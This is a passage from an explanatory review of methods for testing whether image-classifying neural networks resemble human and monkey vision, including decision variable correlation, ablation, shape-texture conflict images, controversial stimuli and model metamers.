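
The correction also removes any real agreement about animals versus vehicles, because the background RDM for these pictures is identical to an RDM for that distinction. No formula can separate background from category here, since the two always occur together. Cui and colleagues proposed a more general correction for input similarity in 2022, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that it can't in general remove the differences caused by symmetries.

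An untrained network, the control used in the earlier brain comparisons, often preserves similarities already present in the pictures. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a decoder could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But comparison with an untrained network won't reveal a shortcut that the trained network has learned. A network trained to rely on the suspected cue, like Dujmović and colleagues' pixel networks, is a better control for that.

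### Decision variable correlation

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that differences in a similarity score should correspond to differences in behaviour. RSA often fails this standard because it counts every difference between activation patterns, including those the task does not depend on. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares only the part of each pattern that helps distinguish two categories.

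For cats and dogs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record each system's activation patterns for the same pictures, and reduce them to the same number of dimensions (25 in this study).
2. In each system, find the direction that best separates cats from dogs.
3. Give every picture a score for its position along that direction. A high score could mean "clearly a cat", and a score near the middle an uncertain case.
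4. Correlate the two systems' scores across the cat pictures alone, then across the dog pictures alone, and average the results.

Computing the correlation within each category is important because any two systems that can tell cats from dogs would score cats higher than dogs. A high correlation within the cats means that the same cats are also easy or difficult for both systems.

Qian and colleagues also correct for noise, much as in the earlier comparison of captioning networks. They split each system's units into two halves and divide the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system, using geometric means for both. If each system's halves correlate at 0.6 and halves from different systems at 0.3, the corrected value is 0.5.

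They applied the method to two macaques and to the next-to-last layer of many networks, using 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The data for each monkey came from 100 neurons in inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier visual area.

| Compared with the monkeys | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
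| 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, more accurate ones matched the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). This fits Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks are not the best models of primate vision. However, an adversarially trained network matched people's ClickMe maps best in their study, while adversarial training did not improve the match with monkeys here. Making a network's saliency maps more human-like may therefore do little to make the network more similar to monkeys' visual cortex.

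Qian and colleagues also compared their measure with error consistency, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies differ by *d*, this score can't exceed

(1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

When two accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, the maximum score is 0.45, so a low score between a person and a network may come partly from a difference in accuracy. Decision variable correlation largely avoids this problem, and a general preference for answering "cat" doesn't affect it.

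A planted pixel should be less likely to distort a comparison of which images are difficult for a network and which are difficult for people. The pixel is in the same place in every cat picture, so it can't explain why some cats are more difficult than others. But a high correlation between the two sets of difficulties still doesn't prove that the network and people use the same features. Small or partly hidden cats are probably difficult for most visual systems, whichever features they use.

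The monkeys also viewed the pictures passively and made no choices about them. The "decisions" come from a decoder that uses the best possible weighted sum of the recorded activity, and a brain may combine its signals differently. The value of 0.57 is a rough reference because it comes from only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to people. A study of human vision could check the scores against behaviour, for example by testing whether people are slower to name the cats that lie close to the boundary with dogs.

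## Testing an explanation by changing the images or the network

Lapuschkin and colleagues made a convincing case that the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag by cutting the tag out of some pictures and pasting it into another. Researchers can test an explanation based on any saliency map or similarity score in the same way. They say which feature they think the network uses, predict how its answers would change without that feature, and then change the pictures or the network to check the prediction. When they compare the network with people, they also need to predict people's answers.

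### The dimensions behind odd-one-out choices

Mahner and colleagues combined saliency maps, activation patterns and edited pictures in one study. Their human data were the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS. To get comparable choices from VGG-16, they ran 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects through it and recorded the activation patterns of the next-to-last layer. For any three pictures, they multiplied the patterns of each pair unit by unit and added up the products. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, and the remaining picture was the odd one out. They simulated 20 million choices this way.

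The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce the choices. Each picture gets a score of zero or more on every dimension, and two pictures count as similar if they score high on the same ones. The fitting procedure started with 150 dimensions, favoured scores of zero, and discarded unneeded dimensions, leaving 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16.

Twelve people looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each of the network's dimensions and gave it a label, such as "food-related", "round", "green" or "stringy". Two experts also rated the dimensions of both people and networks as visual, semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for), mixed or unclear. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while a larger share of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, but it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with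 text.

There were only two raters, but a check based on a language model's representation of the labels gave a similar pattern. A more serious concern is that the task may favour semantic answers. Someone comparing a torch, a candle and a carrot has time to think about what each is for, but may rely much more on appearance when recognising an object at a glance. Mahner and colleagues leave this open. Their result shows a difference in similarity judgements, but people and networks may be closer in rapid recognition.

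### Dimensions that looked human-like

A label such as "animal" is a hypothesis about what a dimension stands for. To test these labels on new pictures, Mahner and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a picture's score on each dimension from the activations of VGG-16's next-to-last layer. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension and more than 85% for most.

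They then examined the dimensions in three ways:

- They computed Grad-CAM maps for a dimension's score instead of a category's. The maps highlighted parts of the picture that fitted the label.
- They used a program that generates realistic pictures, StyleGAN-XL, to search for pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension. These also fitted the labels.
- They edited the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. The scores mostly rose or fell as the labels predicted.

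All this suggested that the network had dimensions much like people's, but Grad-CAM maps and generated pictures mainly show what can make an image score high on a dimension. Neither method tests whether all animals, and only animals, score high on a supposed animal dimension.

Mahner and colleagues compared the human dimensions directly with those of VGG-16. The overall similarity matrices of people and the network correlated at 0.55. They then paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it. The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but the correlations declined steadily after those few. It took 40 network dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement, so the agreement did not come from the best pairs alone.

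The researchers also looked for pictures that scored high on one dimension of a pair and low on the other. Some animals scored high on people's animal dimension but very low on the network's version. Cages, mesh and some natural objects that were not animals scored high on the network's version. The network's "string" dimension also included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The labels described the network's most typical pictures well but did not fit its other pictures.

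Animals often appear behind cage wire in photographs, so the network may have learned to treat wire as a sign of an animal. If so, adding wire mesh in front of a chair should raise the network's animal score for the image.

### Same choice, different dimension

Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions mattered for individual choices by removing one dimension at a time and recomputing the probability of the choice.

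| Object | Food | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1.5 | 1 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 |
| Basketball | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores and adding the products gives a similarity of 2.25 for the orange and the banana, 1 for the orange and the basketball, and 0 for the banana and the basketball. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.72 that the basketball is the odd one out. Without the food dimension, the probability falls to 0.21, so the choice of the basketball depends on that dimension. Without the round dimension, the probability rises to 0.83.

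Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16's choices. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons.

This procedure removes a dimension from a statistical description of the choices but leaves VGG-16 unchanged. The result therefore shows which dimensions the description relies on, not which units the network depends on.

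### Finding the channels that carry the agreement

Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, changed the network itself. They worked with the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, and with people's similarity judgements for 720 pictures in six groups, such as animals, fruits and furniture. They removed one channel at a time, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measured how much the agreement with people changed:

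Alignment Importance Score of channel *k* = ρ(all channels) − ρ(all channels except *k*)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between the network's similarities and people's. If ρ is 0.500 with the channel and 0.499 without it, the channel's score is 0.001. Few channels scored higher than that on average. A negative score means the network agrees better with people when the channel is removed.

To check that the scores were more than noise, Truong and colleagues computed them on 80% of the picture pairs, kept the best set of channels, and used it to predict people's judgements of the other 20%. They did this for two copies of VGG-16, one trained on ImageNet and one on Ecoset, another large collection of photographs. In all twelve combinations of copy and picture group, the selected channels predicted the judgements better than all 512 channels did. But the held-out pairs came from the same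 120 pictures per group as the other pairs, so this test doesn't show that the selection would work for new pictures.

The channels that mattered for one group mostly did not matter for another. The clearest exception was fruits and vegetables, whose scores correlated at 0.67 for the ImageNet copy and 0.48 for the Ecoset copy.

The researchers then made a heat map for each picture. They removed each channel from that picture only, measured how this affected the picture's similarity to the other 119, and averaged the channels' activation maps using the positive scores as weights. These maps show which parts of a picture provide the information that makes the network's comparisons resemble people's, unlike a standard saliency map.

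Truong and colleagues compared them with the output of TranSalNet, a network that predicts where people look. They marked the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated

ratio = share of eye-catching pixels that matter for comparison / share of other pixels that matter for comparison

The average ratio was 12 or 13, depending on the copy of VGG-16. Even in a picture with a ratio of 13, only 41% of the most eye-catching pixels are also among the most important for comparison. The average ratio was about 30 for animals and only 6 or 7 for vegetables and furniture.

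On one picture of a truck, the gaze predictor marked a banner showing colourful peppers, while the comparison map marked the wheels. Truong and colleagues find the focus on wheels reasonable because the lower part of a vehicle distinguishes trucks from cars, buses and trains. The map alone can't show that people compare wheels. If it is right, replacing the truck's wheels with a train's should change people's similarity judgements more than replacing the banner would. A researcher could test this by asking people to judge both versions.

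### Switching off units

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. The researcher fixes a unit's activation at a constant value for every picture and runs the network again. The Alignment Importance Score uses ablation to measure effects on the network's agreement with people, but researchers more often measure effects on accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues did.

Ablation can distinguish between units that have the same selectivity. For example, a network could include four units, A to D. A, B and D respond three times as strongly to horses as to other pictures, so each has a selectivity of 0.5. C has no preference.

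| Switched off | Accuracy on horses | Accuracy on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 85% |
| A | 60% | 84% |
| B | 89% | 85% |
| C | 60% | 55% |
| D | 88% | 85% |
| B and D | 55% | 84% |

Switching off A impairs the recognition of horses in particular. Switching off C impairs it just as much but also damages the recognition of everything else, so it would be wrong to call C a horse unit. Switching off B or D alone has no apparent effect because either can compensate for the other, and the damage appears only when both are off. This is another case of the OR rule, which a researcher who only removes one unit at a time will miss.

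The constant value used to switch off a unit also matters. If a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value they have never received, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Setting it to its average of 5 removes the unit's information about the picture but keeps the value in its normal range. Switching off random units with similar average activations provides a baseline, as random maps do in a deletion test.

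Ablation still doesn't show which feature a unit responds to. Unit A could respond to manes, saddles or grass. Researchers also can't switch off the corresponding unit in a healthy volunteer, so comparisons with people mostly rely on changing the images.

### Images whose shape and texture conflict

The best-known test of this kind comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. But networks trained on photographs may fail on drawings simply because they have never seen any. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to give an object the texture of a different category. They made 1,280 of these pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

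The original objects and textures were all ones that four standard networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%, while the networks' ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22.1% to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue.

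Later researchers have questioned how much of this difference came from the pictures. Style transfer covers the whole background with the texture, as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that began with white backgrounds and gradually restored the original ones. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as more of the background was restored.

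Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. They replaced the conflict test with one that weakens one feature at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 9 pieces and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with 36 smaller pieces. To weaken texture, they smoothed the picture while keeping its main edges. Twenty people and twelve networks then classified the results. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

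| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. However, their edits to the pictures were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing left about half of the texture. A network could do better on the smoothed pictures because of the texture that remained. The comparison between networks and people is more reliable because both saw the same edits. In that comparison, the basic ResNet-50 depended more than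 people did on both local shape and texture, and better training reduced the difference. However, some modern training methods cover up parts of pictures, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the shape-bias score as well as the images. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets the shape right in 80% and the texture in 20%. People also agreed less about the textures in the original images than about the shapes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

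Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures that show shape or texture alone, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The new score depends on where the correct answer ranks among all of a network's categories:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank of the correct category

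Second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can be good at both or at neither. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of networks trained on much larger datasets, preferred shape.

However, the new test removes the conflict between shape and texture and measures how well a network can use each one alone. A network that can use both might still rely on texture when the two conflict. The original finding therefore still holds for the pictures it tested, on which people mostly answered by shape and the networks of 2018 mostly by texture. The broader claim that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased has not held up well, because the result changes with the pictures, the score and the training.

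### Images on which two networks disagree

The conflict images test a hypothesis that researchers already had. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) instead use the networks' own classifications to find test images. Their program searches for a picture that one network classifies as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. People can't agree with both networks, so every such picture counts against at least one of them as a model of human vision.

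The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a score:

controversy = min(*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7))

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.1 for a 7 and 0.8 for a 3. The four values are then 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the controversy score is 0.8. Because the score is the minimum of the four values, it is high only if both networks are confident. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

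In one experiment, 30 people rated which digits they saw in 100 ordinary handwritten digits and 720 controversial pictures made using nine digit-recognition models. In another, 60 people rated pictures made using seven models that classify tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat and horse.

When the program made pictures that two ordinary discriminative networks classified differently, the pictures usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks as models of human judgement. When one network was discriminative and the other generative, people usually saw the digit that the generative network assigned. The best model of people's digit judgements was generative, and the best for photographs combined discriminative and generative training, but no model reached the noise ceiling.

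Testing on ordinary pictures alone would have produced different winners. On those pictures, the winning digit model predicted people's judgements less well than the discriminative networks did, and a fine-tuned VGG-16 did best on the photographs.

The success of generative and mixed training fits Chang Ortega and colleagues' results. But Golan and colleagues' models differed in many ways, so their result is weaker evidence about generative training than about the individual models. The method also takes much more work with more categories. Ten categories give 90 ordered pairs for each pair of models, while ImageNet's 1,000 categories give 999,000, so a study of ImageNet networks would have to sample a few of them.

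### Images that a network treats as identical

A model metamer requires only one network, unlike a controversial picture, which requires two. It is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activations as a natural picture at a chosen stage of the network, although the two pictures may look completely different.

The unit described at the start has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Its activation is 1 when its two pixels have brightness 1 and 0.5, and also when they have brightness 0.9 and 0.3, because 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1. The two inputs are metamers for that unit, and any later part of the network that receives only this activation will respond to both in the same way.

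Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for whole stages of networks. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a stage matched those for a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of pictures and the network put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores the same things as people do when they recognise a dog, people should still see a dog in a metamer made from a photograph of one. The researchers asked people for a category rather than whether they could tell the metamer from the photograph, because people might notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising the object.

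People recognised metamers from early stages of the networks. For all ten standard vision networks, recognition then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the final stage, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks that recognise speech gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs, which had made ResNet-50 favour shape, did not make its metamers any easier to recognise. A network can therefore become more human-like on the conflict images and still classify an image that looks like noise to people as a dog.

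Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Among adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so resistance to being fooled does not explain the improvement.

Metamers show that a high similarity score can guarantee little. If researchers replaced every photograph in an RSA study with its metamer for a late layer, the network's RDM for that layer would hardly change, but people would be comparing patches of noise.

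People tended to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its late-layer metamers for single networks were again unrecognisable, but images made to match several networks at once could look natural.

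The search method also affects which pictures it finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients and found pictures that were further from the original than metamers are. Other networks still recognised these pictures better than they recognised late-layer metamers of standard networks. *MAME*, another recent method, uses people's responses to guide the search. Metamers that people can't recognise prove that a network ignores differences that people rely on, but they don't show how often this affects its answers to real photographs. Recognisable metamers are weaker evidence, since another search might find pictures that people can't recognise.

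### From a map to an experiment

Suppose a network's saliency map and people's clicks both mark the head in photographs of horses. The network may recognize horses by the shape of the head, or by the bridle if most of the horses in its training pictures wore one. The map fits both explanations, but they predict different responses to a horse without a bridle or another animal wearing one.

| Picture | If the network uses head shape | If the network uses the bridle |
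|---|---|---|
| Horse's head with a bridle | horse | horse |
| Horse's head without a bridle | horse | cow |
| Cow's head with a bridle | cow | horse |
| Cow's head without a bridle | cow | cow |

Only the two middle rows can separate the explanations, and ordinary photographs contain few such pictures. A researcher could test the explanations as follows.

1. Write down both predictions and the results that would reject them. If only head shape matters, for example, adding a bridle should have no more effect than adding a similar strap elsewhere.
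2. Make all four versions from many different photographs, changing nothing else. Crop them to the head, because a cow's body would give the answer away. Also make a version with a strap of the same size and colour across the neck, which shows how much the editing itself matters.
3. Check that both cues are visible. If people can't make out the bridle in a brief glimpse, their indifference to it means nothing.
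4. Give people and the network the same pictures and the same two answers. For the network, compare its scores for horse and cow. For people, keep the exposure short enough that they make some mistakes, since near-perfect accuracy can hide a small influence of the bridle.
5. Calculate how much each cue changes the share of "horse" answers, averaged over the two versions of the other cue. Test the difference between people and the network by resampling both people and photographs.

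Suppose the results are as follows.

| Share of "horse" answers | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse's head with a bridle | 98% | 97% |
| Horse's head without a bridle | 96% | 55% |
| Cow's head with a bridle | 6% | 60% |
| Cow's head without a bridle | 2% | 5% |
| Effect of the bridle | 3 points | 48.5 points |
| Effect of head shape | 93 points | 43.5 points |

On horses with bridles, the network and people are almost indistinguishable. The other pictures rule out both simple explanations, because the network uses head shape and the bridle about equally, while people hardly use the bridle. If the strap on the neck had changed the network's answers as much as the bridle did, the researcher would have to attribute the change to the editing instead.

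The researcher can then find the units that respond more strongly to heads with bridles, switch them off together, and repeat the test. If the effect of the bridle shrinks and the effect of head shape remains, the network needs those units for its shortcut. If neither effect changes, either other units can supply the same information or those units never influenced the answer.
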